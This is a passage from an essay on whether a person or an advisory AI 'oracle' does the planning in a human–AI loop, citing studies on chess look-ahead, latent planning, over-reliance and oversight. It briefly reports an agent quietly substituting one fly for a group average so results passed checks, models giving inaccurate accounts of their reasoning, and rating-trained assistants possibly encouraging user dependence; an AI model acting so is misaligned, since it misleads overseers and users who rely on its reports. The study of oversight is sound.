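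Nearly all the models got the first total right, but even the best of those that answered without writing out any reasoning had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right. Separate tests showed that the models could look up a number or add two numbers almost perfectly over many turns. They had trouble keeping the running total while also looking up and adding numbers.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of its totals were wrong. The more errors they planted, the more often the model went wrong on turn 100, even though they marked each new total only on whether it followed correctly from the last one. They call this self-conditioning. It may happen because a model that has learned to continue text continues a record full of errors with more errors. Larger models were no less prone to it, but models trained to reason at length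 before answering did not show the effect. Deleting the older turns helped the other models.

The baker's notebook is a record of this kind, and a run of bad sales estimates in it might make an oracle more likely to produce another. She could avoid this by passing on only the present state of the business. But then the question would contain no sign that an earlier step was a mistake, and this same weakness stopped the step-by-step runs in Checkers Jumping. The right amount of history is somewhere in between, and probably differs from one oracle to another.

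These figures describe models from 2025, and Sinha and colleagues do not claim that they are permanent. GPT-5 could already add up 2,176 numbers in a single answer with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If one answer can reliably cover two thousand small steps, the loop needs far fewer answers.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Problems about running totals and disks have exact answers, but the research organisation Ought (2020) tried a similar division of labour with people on questions of interpretation. It was studying factored cognition, the idea that people can do complicated thinking by splitting it into pieces, each of which someone can handle without knowing the rest.

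An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim from smaller claims, each supported by quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step, such as one smaller claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

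Ought analysed 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the two-layer argument, the method classified 69 per cent of the claims correctly. It accepted 11 claims, only one of which was false, but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. These figures are somewhat inflated because Ought chose the cut-off for passing a step after seeing the data, and another cut-off gave 55 per cent. A one-layer argument reached 65 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show that the second layer helped.

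The judges also tended to err towards believing claims. On most steps their average estimate was above 50 per cent, even when the claim was false. Averaging their estimates would have let more false claims through, and the 69 per cent figure came from relying on the most sceptical judge at each step.

In one example, an expert defended the false claim that a film was about high-school activists, using quotations from a review that described them as "rich kids" and "brats". The rest of the review showed that they were adults, but the evidence was scattered, and the opposing expert could quote only 200 characters. A judge could reason faultlessly about that step and still get it wrong, because the step didn't include enough evidence of the activists' age.

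The plan in this experiment came from experts who had read the whole review, and Ought had told them to pick claims that suited a two-layer argument. Even with that help, dividing up the text lost some of its meaning. The baker's notes could lose meaning in the same way, since "The landlord was friendly" may leave out the tone of voice that would have warned her.

### A relay without a plan

In the autumn of 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to work in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. A typical easy one asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared page of notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The website checked final answers automatically. Nobody divided the problems up in advance,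 so the players had to do that during their ten minutes.

They started 40 problems and solved four, spending 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes a problem. The organisers estimated that one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes. The comparison is loose because the time was spread unevenly, the players had little practice at working this way, and the organisers ran no proper control group. The relay was probably less efficient than working alone, but nobody can say by how much.

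One player in the chains recalled opening ten pages of notes on everything others had tried, with no clear next step, and spending the whole ten minutes reading. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a job that needed no understanding of the wider problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, 41 players worked on one problem, and an error in a single line of code remained at the end because ten minutes was too short to understand both the problem and the program well enough to find it.

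Some players began to organise the work by marking parts of the notes that later players could skip, or by using their own turn to tidy the page and list the next steps. In at least one set of notes, the players wrote down a policy of spending some turns only on organisation. So a strategy for dividing the work can begin to emerge from short turns, though here it emerged too slowly.

A modern language model reads ten pages in seconds, so an oracle would probably have less difficulty than the relay's players did. Faster reading would have helped the player with ten pages of failed attempts, but somebody would still have had to think of the prime-number test.

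### Carrying out a plan and finding one

Short answers went furthest on the puzzles, where the researchers had already worked out the steps, and did worst in the relay, where nobody had. These experiments don't establish that short answers can carry out a strategy but can't find one, because the relay differed from the puzzles in almost every other way too. It used people, harder problems and much more complicated notes.

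A smaller experiment by Meyerson and colleagues points the other way. They had GPT-4.1 mini multiply large numbers without telling it which steps to take. Some calls to the model proposed ways to split the problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and other calls voted on the proposals. The system then split each simpler problem in the same way, down to a fixed depth. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers.

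In this case the model itself found how to divide the problem, using short answers, but the researchers designed the procedure of splitting and voting. Multiplication is also close to the easiest possible case, since children learn a way to break it up in school. Meyerson and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. They leave open whether some important problems have no good division into small steps, or only divisions that would take too many resources to find.

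Expanding a bakery may require a strategy even though each step is easy to carry out, because someone has to work out the order of the steps. A second shop needs a manager, and a manager takes a year to train, so the apprentice has to start before the baker looks for premises. If the human directs the work, she may see this order herself and use her own foresight to judge the oracle's suggestions. The loop's success is then weak evidence that the oracle could have found the strategy. If she only carries out the oracle's answers, the order has to come from those answers, either bit by bit through the notes or all at once.

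An experiment could separate the two abilities by varying both whether a strategy is supplied and how long the answers are. Pushkin and Abbé compared long answers with short ones, but they always supplied the strategy. The task should be new, so that the model can't recall a published solution. The experimenters could invent a simulated company with unfamiliar rules and score it after 1,000 decisions. They would give the same model the same amount of computing in all four conditions. The scores here are made up to show how to read the result.

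| | Expert supplies the plan | Nobody supplies a plan |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working continuously | 90 | 80 |
| Separate short answers joined by notes | 85 | 20 |

With these scores, cutting the work into short answers lowers the score by 5 points when the model has a plan and by 60 when it doesn't. The extra 55 points would measure how much harder it is to find a strategy through short answers than to follow one that way. If the bottom right score were 75, the drop would be 5 points in both columns, and the short answers would have produced a strategy about as well as the continuous agent did.

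A simple script should carry out the answers, so that a person's judgment can't improve them. The experimenters would also have to limit the length of every answer, including the notes it adds. Otherwise the model could write a complete strategy on the first turn and follow it for the other 999. They could test that possibility separately by allowing one long answer at the start and only short ones afterwards. If this version matched the continuous agent while the version with only short answers failed, the strategy would have come from the first answer.

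## Whether a single next step already contains the planning

A three-word answer can depend on as much planning as a complete written strategy, because an oracle can compare many possible futures and then print only the step that came out best. The planning is harder to recognise in the short answer, because someone who reads "Hire an apprentice" can't tell whether the oracle looked ten years ahead or repeated a common piece of advice.

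### Putting ten years into one number

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to fit long-run consequences into a single number. Let $s$ be the present situation, $a$ an action available in it, $r$ the reward that the action brings at once, and $s'$ the situation that follows. The optimal long-run value of the action, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the total reward to expect from taking it now and making the best possible choices from then on:

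$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance events, and $a'$ stands for the actions available in the next situation. The policy $\pi^*$ takes whichever action has the highest long-run value:

$$\pi^*(s)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

In a task with a fixed last step, someone who follows this rule every time gets the highest expected total reward that any policy could achieve. Nothing comes after the last morning, so the action with the highest $Q^*$ then is the one with the highest expected reward that morning. On the morning before, $Q^*$ adds the best expected reward then available on the last morning to that day's own, so the action with the highest $Q^*$ is the best choice for the two mornings together. The same argument works back to the first morning.

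The rule only compares a few scores and picks the highest, so all the foresight is in the scores. When the experienced retailer scored each answer by the good she expected it to do over ten years, she was in effect estimating $Q^*$. An overseer's forecast plays a similar role in MONA. If the scores were exact, the highest-scoring oracle would give the advice that leads to the best ten years.

### Three questions about the same choice

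Suppose the baker can spend Saturday in one of two ways, with rewards in thousands of pounds. Catering a wedding (action A) pays 1 now and nothing later. Showing a bank manager round the shop (action B) pays 0 now but leads to a loan offer worth 10 to the business. So $Q^*(s,A)=1+0=1$ and $Q^*(s,B)=0+10=10$.

| Her question | Answer | Total | Who compared the futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which action pays most now? | A | 1 | Nobody |
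| Which action leads to the highest total? | B | 10 | The oracle |
| How do I reach the situation worth 10? | B | 10 | The baker |

When she asks for the highest total, the oracle has to work out that she can get a loan and that it beats the wedding. When she asks how to get the loan, she has already made that comparison herself. The answer and the total are the same in both cases, so a reader would need to see her question, not just the oracle's reply or the bakery's accounts, to tell who did the planning.

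The division is less clear when the goal is further away. If the loan were twenty steps away, the oracle would have to plan those steps, even though she had chosen the goal.

The value of 10 also assumes that she makes good choices after the bank manager's visit. Suppose she has only a 5 per cent chance of handling the application properly and gets nothing if she doesn't. Action B is then worth 0.5 on average, so she should cater the wedding instead. Good choices later are a reasonable assumption if she returns to the oracle every morning and follows its advice, but they may not be if she asks only once. The best next step can therefore depend on whether she will keep consulting the oracle.

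### Playing whatever the engine recommends

A person who knows nothing about chess except how the pieces move will beat almost any human opponent if she shows the position to a chess engine on each turn and plays the move it recommends. This is true even though each answer is a single move and the engine may keep no record of the game between turns.

Chess engines such as Stockfish choose moves by trying out many sequences of moves and replies, scoring the positions at the end, and working back to the best move now. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without this search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing.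 They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the estimate for a given position and move. To play, their program ran the network on each legal move and chose the one with the highest predicted value, which is the rule for $\pi^*$ with a learned approximation in place of $Q^*$.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in its training data, so memory can't explain the result.

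This network is about as myopic as an oracle can be. Training scored each number separately against an estimate Stockfish had already made, and no game the network played affected what it learned. A person who carried out its moves would still play whole games at grandmaster level.

The network had a weakness in winning positions, where it could switch from one winning plan to another without finishing any of them. The training data gave every forced win a value of 100 per cent, whether it took three moves or thirty, so several moves tied for the highest value, and the network had no record of its earlier moves. Ruoss and colleagues' program got round this by using Stockfish's choice when the five best moves all looked certain to win, so its rating depends slightly on Stockfish's search. The baker could have the same problem. If franchising and borrowing were equally good ways to reach forty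 shops, an oracle with no record of its earlier answers might recommend a franchise agreement one day and a loan the next.

The network did worse against other programs, with a rating of 2299, and it didn't fully match Stockfish. But Ruoss and colleagues themselves say that the networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which also play without search, outperform theirs at a comparable size and with less computing.

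### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network that doesn't run a search program might still look ahead inside its calculations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this in the network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with search (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). They turned the search off, so the network produced its move in a single pass through its 15 layers. To make look-ahead likely, they used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version did not.

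In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook then checkmates on h4. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square. Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much the network's preference for the right first move fell. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the most important square was the destination of the player's second move, h4 in this puzzle. At one layer, replacing that square's numbers had an average effect large enough to cut the right first move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. A simple classifier could also predict the player's best second move from the internal numbers with 92 per cent accuracy, before either side had moved.

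Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network takes account of the player's own moves up to three turns ahead, though the evidence for the third turn was weak. The results varied a lot with the type of position. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one promising line of play, the network often switched to another, which suggests it had considered both.

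An oracle's answer may not follow from its look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers had the winning move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but later layers moved the choice towards safer play, often away from a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the network's internal numbers away from this preference for safety, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. An oracle for bakers might similarly work out that closing the first shop is the best step and still recommend keeping it open, because the advice in its training data is usually cautious.

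### Planning inside language models

An oracle that gives business advice would probably be a language model, and the evidence for long hidden plans is weaker for such models. The best-known example is a rhyme in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". It represented this word internally before writing the line, and when the researchers changed the representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

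Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this kind of result to define planning that a model doesn't write down. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). The baker plans backward when she hires an apprentice now because the second shop will need a manager.

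Hanna and Ameisen tested models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". The model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) got "an" right more than 80 per cent of the time, while the smallest models always chose "a". Suppressing the internal features for "accountant" made correct answers less likely. In rhyming couplets, they could steer the larger models to a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme generally didn't set it up any better than the original words had, so they found little backward planning over a whole line.

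The researchers changed the model's internal numbers instead of only reading them. This matters because information can be compatible with a plan without causing the output, a distinction made in *Where's the Plan?* (2026). For example, a model counting 2, 4, 6 has predictable later outputs without having a plan. Studies that only look for information about later words give mixed results. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports limited foresight except on tasks with a regular structure, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that such information fades quickly in grammar tasks but lasts longer when the model has to find a path.

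*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps a model can plan without writing them down. Each test used a map with several paths of equal length leading out from a centre. The model received the connections and the end point of one path, and had to name the first stop on the way there. Since all the paths look alike near the centre, it had to trace the connections. Models the researchers trained on this task learned to plan at most five steps, although a model trained on five-step maps could then handle up to eight. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, managed seven after seeing a few examples. To count as successful at these depths, a model only had to do detectably better than chance. A model trained to write out its reasoning solved maps that needed twenty steps, the most the researchers tried.

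So a limit on the length of the final answer doesn't limit the planning much if the oracle can write privately first. It could write ten thousand words of reasoning about the next ten years before answering "Call three landlords."

However, even a written plan may have little influence on the answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, 2026) had language models play a board game in which four pieces in a row win. They collected every move and reply that the models considered in writing, then compared formulas for predicting which move a model would choose. For every model they analysed, a formula that scored only the position right after each candidate move predicted the choice better than one that used everything the model had written about later moves. When exactly one of the two formulas was right, it was the first 1,236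 times and the second 512 times.

Considering more moves helped the models win, mainly because they compared more first moves rather than looking further ahead. These results come only from models whose full reasoning the researchers could read, which excluded leading commercial ones. The short-sighted formula also rewards three pieces in a row, which is valuable only because of what can happen next. A player who has learned the value of such patterns can benefit from foresight without looking ahead when choosing a move.

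### When the planning took place

Foresight can therefore enter a short answer while the oracle computes it, during training, or through imitation of people who planned. One oracle can combine all three, but each has different implications for whether the oracle counts as myopic.

If the oracle plans while answering, only its training is myopic. Stockfish's search is this kind of planning, and so is a language model's written reasoning when the answer depends on it. Such an oracle can respond to unforeseen news. If the baker reports that the council has moved the tram line, the oracle can work out the consequences for each site.

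When an oracle absorbs planning in training, the comparison of options happens before the oracle gets a question. Stockfish spent the equivalent of 24 years evaluating moves, and Ruoss and colleagues' network learned to approximate the results. Such an oracle may give far-sighted advice even though it doesn't look ahead when it answers. Its advice also serves the aim behind the training scores, which here was winning at chess. But the advice depends on the world staying much as it was during training. If the rules changed so that stalemate counted as a win, the network's value estimates would be wrong until someone retrained it, whereas a programmer could give a searching engine the new rule. Kenton and colleagues' causal test of agency is based on this kind of adaptation.

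The line between planning absorbed in training and planning done while answering is blurry. Leela's network learned to reproduce the moves a search chose, and Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead inside the network. Training a network only to match a planner's conclusions can apparently teach it to do some of the planning too.

A similar network for bakeries would be much harder to make. Stockfish could score billions of moves because the rules of chess determine which position follows each one. No program can simulate ten years of a bakery in a twentieth of a second. Records of real businesses show what happened to people who took the corner site, but not how the same people would have done at the market. Training could reward the oracle for how its own advice turned out, but then it would no longer be strictly myopic. Experts could score the options instead, but their scores would reflect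 only their own foresight.

Imitating human text provides some of that foresight without needing scores. In Ruoss and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older general-purpose language model that had learned mainly by continuing text, reached a rating of 1755 against other programs and solved 66.5 per cent of the puzzles. A model that gives business advice could likewise recommend training a manager before opening a second shop, because many shopkeepers have written about the problems they had when they didn't. Gwern Branwen writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the danger of planning inside a supposedly passive tool seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

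An imitating oracle can be trained myopically and do little planning of its own, but its advice reflects how far ahead the writers it imitates looked and what they wanted. Advice from founders who planned to sell within three years would suit the baker badly. The oracle's advice may also fail her in circumstances that nobody has written about, unless the oracle has learned to plan as well as to repeat the results of the writers' planning.

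Ordinary text prediction seems to put only weak pressure on a model to learn this. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in training the model always continues from the human's words, so if it fails to prepare for a later word, the human has already prepared for it. They expect more pressure to plan when a model has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, as in some reinforcement learning. This pressure can exist even if each episode ends with the answer. A myopic oracle may therefore have strong incentives to plan within its reasoning, but none to influence what happens after the baker reads the answer.

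### Replacing the person, then the oracle

An experiment could estimate where the planning happens in a particular loop by replacing one part at a time. The experimenter would first measure how well a person and an oracle do together, then replace the person with a passive executor, and finally bring the original person back and replace the oracle with a weaker one. If performance drops more with the weaker oracle than with the passive executor, that suggests the original oracle was doing most of the planning.

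Chess gives a rough idea of how it would work. Replacing the novice with a passive executor would change nothing, because she already is one. To weaken the oracle, we could switch off Leela's search. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela had a rating of 2858 when it searched and 2292 when its network proposed a move without searching. Under the standard rating formula, that 566-point gap means the searching version would take about 96 per cent of the points in a match between the two.

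The result can also change as engines improve. Branwen describes the history of advanced chess, in which people play with an engine's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. Later, players relied mostly on the engine but still gained a lot by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Replacing the player with someone who only carried out the engine's moves would have made the team much weaker in the early years, but might have made it stronger later.

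The table applies the test to three imaginary bakers, with invented numbers of shops after ten years.

| Who is in the loop | Baker who asks "what next?" | Baker who sets the subgoals | Baker and oracle who can both plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original person, original oracle | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Passive executor, original oracle | 38 | 9 | 37 |
| Original person, weaker oracle | 6 | 31 | 36 |
| Passive executor, weaker oracle | 4 | 5 | 3 |

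For the baker who asks "what next?", the weaker oracle leads to 34 fewer shops and the passive executor to only two fewer, so the oracle was probably doing the planning. For the baker who sets the subgoals, the person matters more. In the last column, either replacement alone makes almost no difference, but replacing both leaves the bakery with only three shops, because neither the person nor the oracle can make up for the other any longer. Testing only one replacement at a time could therefore suggest that very little planning was going on, so the experiment would need all four combinations.

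The results can also mislead if a replacement is too different from the original or too similar to it. An oracle that answered at random would make almost any person look unimportant, while one only slightly worse than the original would make the person look like the source of the whole strategy. Experimenters should try several weaker oracles and people with different amounts of experience.

A weaker oracle may also know less rather than plan less. If it gets the food hygiene rules wrong, the bakery could fail for reasons unrelated to foresight. A better test would keep the same model and limit how much it can reason before it answers. Chen and colleagues did this with one model in their board game, and it won more often when it could reason for longer. But this method only measures the planning the model does before each answer. The model keeps whatever foresight it absorbed in training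 or copied from people, so the test would underestimate the oracle's part in the planning.

The passive executor must not inherit the original person's plan, either. If the baker's notebook contains the line "train a manager before looking for the second shop" and the executor pastes it into every question, the executor is still using the baker's foresight, and the loss from replacing the baker will look smaller than it should. The executor should start with an empty notebook and only the aim of owning forty shops.

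## Whether the person checks the advice or only carries it out

A directing human can change an oracle's plan by refusing a step, delaying it until after another, or interpreting it in her own way. For example, a baker told to cut staff costs might close an hour earlier and keep the apprentice. A passive executor does the physical work and leaves the plan unchanged.

The same woman can question every answer in January and, by November, carry out the answers without checking them. The argument that she is the planner is then no longer sound, even though the oracle hasn't changed.

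### When checking stops being worth the trouble

She doesn't have to be lazy for this to happen. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check catches the mistake, $L$ the loss from following a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of the check. Checking pays when

$$p\,d\,L > c$$

If a check takes half an hour that she values at £20 and catches half of all mistakes, and a mistake costs £2,000, then checking pays as long as more than 2 per cent of answers are wrong. She has to estimate that percentage from experience. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for someone who starts with no idea of the odds, the chance that the next answer is wrong is $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ correct answers in a row. After 48 mornings of correct answers, her estimate falls to 2 per cent, and after that a check costs more than it saves.

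By the same calculation, if an answer could cost her £200,000, she should keep checking for 4,998 good mornings, which is longer than the whole ten years. But she has to notice which answers carry that risk, and noticing them is already part of checking. Someone who has stopped reading closely will treat a personal guarantee as just another form to sign. Her record may also mislead her, since 48 good answers about flour and opening hours are little evidence that the first answer on loans will be good.

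A better oracle speeds up the change because $p$ falls faster. Her chance of catching a mistake probably falls too, as the business grows into areas she knows less about. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of how people supervise AI agents, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a highly reliable system can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and its failures are harder to notice.

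### How often people follow wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured what people do when an AI system gives them a wrong answer. Their three experiments used short problems with a tempting wrong answer. A similar problem is how long 100 ovens need to bake 100 loaves if five ovens bake five loaves in five minutes. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. Participants could consult a chatbot and were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others.

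In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the problems. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it had the right answer and 31.5 per cent when it had the wrong one. The last figure is well below the score for people working alone, so some participants must have accepted a wrong answer to a problem they could have solved themselves. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77 per cent against 65), although about half of what it told them was wrong.

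The later experiments added a 30-second limit for some people. Others got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and immediately learned whether they were right.

| Group | People in the group | Wrong advice followed, when they consulted the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 238 | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 257 | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds a problem | 228 | 72.3% |
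| Third, no reward or feedback | 212 | 80.0% |
| Third, reward and immediate feedback | 238 | 57.7% |

Reward and feedback together more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected, from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. The experiment can't separate their effects. This matters for the bakery because the baker has a strong incentive to judge well but gets no quick feedback on her biggest decisions.

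People also differed widely in how much they relied on the AI. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never. Across the experiments, those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. So a loop with a sceptical baker may behave quite differently from one with a trusting baker, even with the same oracle.

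### When a checker makes the results worse

Participants in the first experiment also rejected 7.3 per cent of the chatbot's correct answers. If the baker treats her oracle the same way and it is right 95 per cent of the time, she follows good advice on $0.95 \times 0.927$, or 88 per cent, of mornings. Rejecting bad advice makes her right on at most another $0.05 \times 0.202$, or 1 per cent. She is then right about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent if she always followed the advice.

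An earlier study, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found a similar pattern across 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations did better at tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. Where the AI was stronger, giving people the final decision tended to lower the score. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time.

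So a sensible baker with a very good oracle has a reason besides saving time to become a passive executor. But an average score can hide the value of preventing a rare, large loss. If her needless refusals cost £50 a week, or £26,000 over ten years, and in that time she stops one guarantee that would have cost £200,000, she comes out £174,000 ahead, even though a count of right and wrong decisions would show her making the loop worse.

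### People who come back for the next instruction

Some people already use AI much as a passive executor would. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Claude.ai is Anthropic's chat service, and the two lead researchers worked at Anthropic. AI models read and sorted the conversations to protect privacy.

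The third category comes closest to the loop. In one group of conversations, people asked what to do, accepted the wording they were given and came back for instructions at each step. They did this with romantic messages, job applications and legal documents, and some asked the AI to think for them. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases, in which someone handed over many decisions in several parts of life.

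That figure doesn't measure how common passive execution is. Sharma and colleagues filtered out purely technical conversations and counted delegation only where a person's values were at stake, so a programmer who pasted in every command unread wouldn't be counted. They also distinguish deference from disempowerment, since someone can follow all the advice she is given and get exactly what she wants. Passive execution could therefore be much more common than the severe cases.

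The evidence that people drift towards carrying out advice without checking it is only weak. Within a conversation, people most often handed over successive decisions without raising the stakes, though a substantial number did escalate. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't explain the rise, which may reflect a change in who leaves ratings. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its oracle on such ratings might therefore reward it for encouraging dependence, even if each rating concerned only the conversation just finished.

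None of this research follows the same person for months. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations one at a time, so the baker's ten years would appear as thousands of unrelated conversations. Shaw and Nave describe their experiments as a snapshot. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to Vaccaro and colleagues, argues for experiments that test how people learn, because without learning they can't adapt the way they work with AI. With practice the baker might get better at spotting bad advice, or she might stop looking for it. A researcher could test this by following new business owners for a year, slipping a harmless wrong answer into the advice every few weeks with their consent, and recording whether they caught more or fewer over time.

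### HustleGPT

On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall publicly set out to be its passive executor. He told the model that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" with $100, and that its only goal was to turn this into as much money as possible in the shortest time without breaking the law. Fall would be its link to the physical world and would report the cash total. He promised, "I will do everything you say", according to a forum post that reproduces the prompt, *HustleGPT is an AI experiment in capitalism*, though he ruled out manual labour. GPT-4 acted only by answering him, so it was in the position of an oracle.

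GPT-4 proposed a website that would recommend environmentally friendly products and earn a commission on sales. It named the business Green Gadget Guru, laid out the site and wrote the instructions for an image generator to make the logo. According to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*, Fall paid $8.16 for the web address and $29 for hosting, and GPT-4 told him to spend $40 on advertising, which would have left $22.84 of the original $100.

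Strangers then asked to invest, and Fall let GPT-4 accept, refuse or negotiate. One of them paid $100 for 4 per cent of the revenue. Accounts of the total raised differ. Fall's interview in Mercury's *How to use AI to bootstrap* (2023) gives $1,378.84 in a single day, while The Hustle says he claimed about $7,800 after four days. The business took in $130, mostly from promoted tweets about the experiment, and the site sold nothing. On 12 April, when the site still had one article and some placeholder text, Fall announced that he would put his other work first.

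| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The goal, the $100 and the limits | Fall |
| The type of business, its name and its advertising budget | GPT-4 |
| The web address | Both, after GPT-4's first suggestion cost too much |
| Publishing the experiment on Twitter | Fall |
| A new target of $100,000 on the second day | Fall |
| Terms for investors | GPT-4 |
| Giving the project less time | Fall |

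GPT-4 made most of the business decisions, but Fall's decision to tell people about the project brought in the money. Fortune (2023) reported that his following grew from fewer than 4,000 to more than 96,000 within weeks, and it is hard to see where else the investors and the paid tweets could have come from. Fall told Mercury that he had wanted to "put the robot in charge and act as its servant", but he still supplied the publicity and some of the direction. He found it useful, for example, to know which basic questions a new business has to answer.

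A single trial with no comparison can't show how much GPT-4 would have earned through an executor nobody had heard of, though the site's lack of sales is a bad sign. Models have also improved greatly since 2023, so the $130 doesn't indicate what an oracle could earn now. The division of decisions is the more useful result because it shows how easily an observer could credit the oracle with something the person did.

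### Reasonable steps in an unreasonable order

A baker who checks every answer can still end up with a bad plan, because the fault may lie in how the steps fit together. Passi and Singh saw this in a laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing AI agents on routine analyses. One task was to label each frame of a video according to whether a walking fly's leg was on the ground. The work could involve two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. If the agent doesn't adjust for this when it passes data between them, every label shifts by one frame, even though the program runs without errors and the graph looks right.

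Another task was to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but it used one fly to stand for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the final numbers passed the test, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they went back over the agent's steps. A person who checks only the result therefore has weak evidence that the method behind it will work next time.

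In the bakery, the fault could build up over a year of sensible deals. In March the oracle recommends buying all the flour from one mill, which gives a 10 per cent discount. In June it recommends the mill's offer of 90 days' credit. In September the mill agrees to guarantee the lease on a second shop, and in December it offers cheaper flour in return for the right to take over the business if a payment is ever late. The baker checks each offer and finds it worth more than it costs, but by Christmas one bad month could make her miss a payment and lose the business.

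This can happen without anyone intending it. A strictly myopic oracle has no incentive to spread a scheme over several answers, but it could still recommend all four deals because each was the best offer available that morning. Reading each answer more carefully wouldn't help her much. She would see the danger if she asked in December what a missed payment would do, given everything she had already signed.

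That kind of check gets harder as the business grows. Ten commitments form 45 pairs that can interact, and a hundred form 4,950. She can't examine them all every morning, so she might review everything once a quarter and check only individual answers in between. She would still not catch the mill's four deals in time if the payment fell due before the next review.

Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight of agents: people need to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before a failure causes damage. An oracle does better than an agent on control, because nothing happens until the baker acts. It does no better on the first two conditions, because a short answer leaves out the alternatives the oracle considered and what it assumed about her cash.

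A fuller answer would show the baker more but take longer to check. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. Most bakers probably wouldn't read that much before opening the shop. Passi and Singh add that a model's account of its reasoning is often incomplete or wrong, so even a patient reader could approve a step for reasons that had little to do with why the oracle recommended it.

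### Whether she can stop in time

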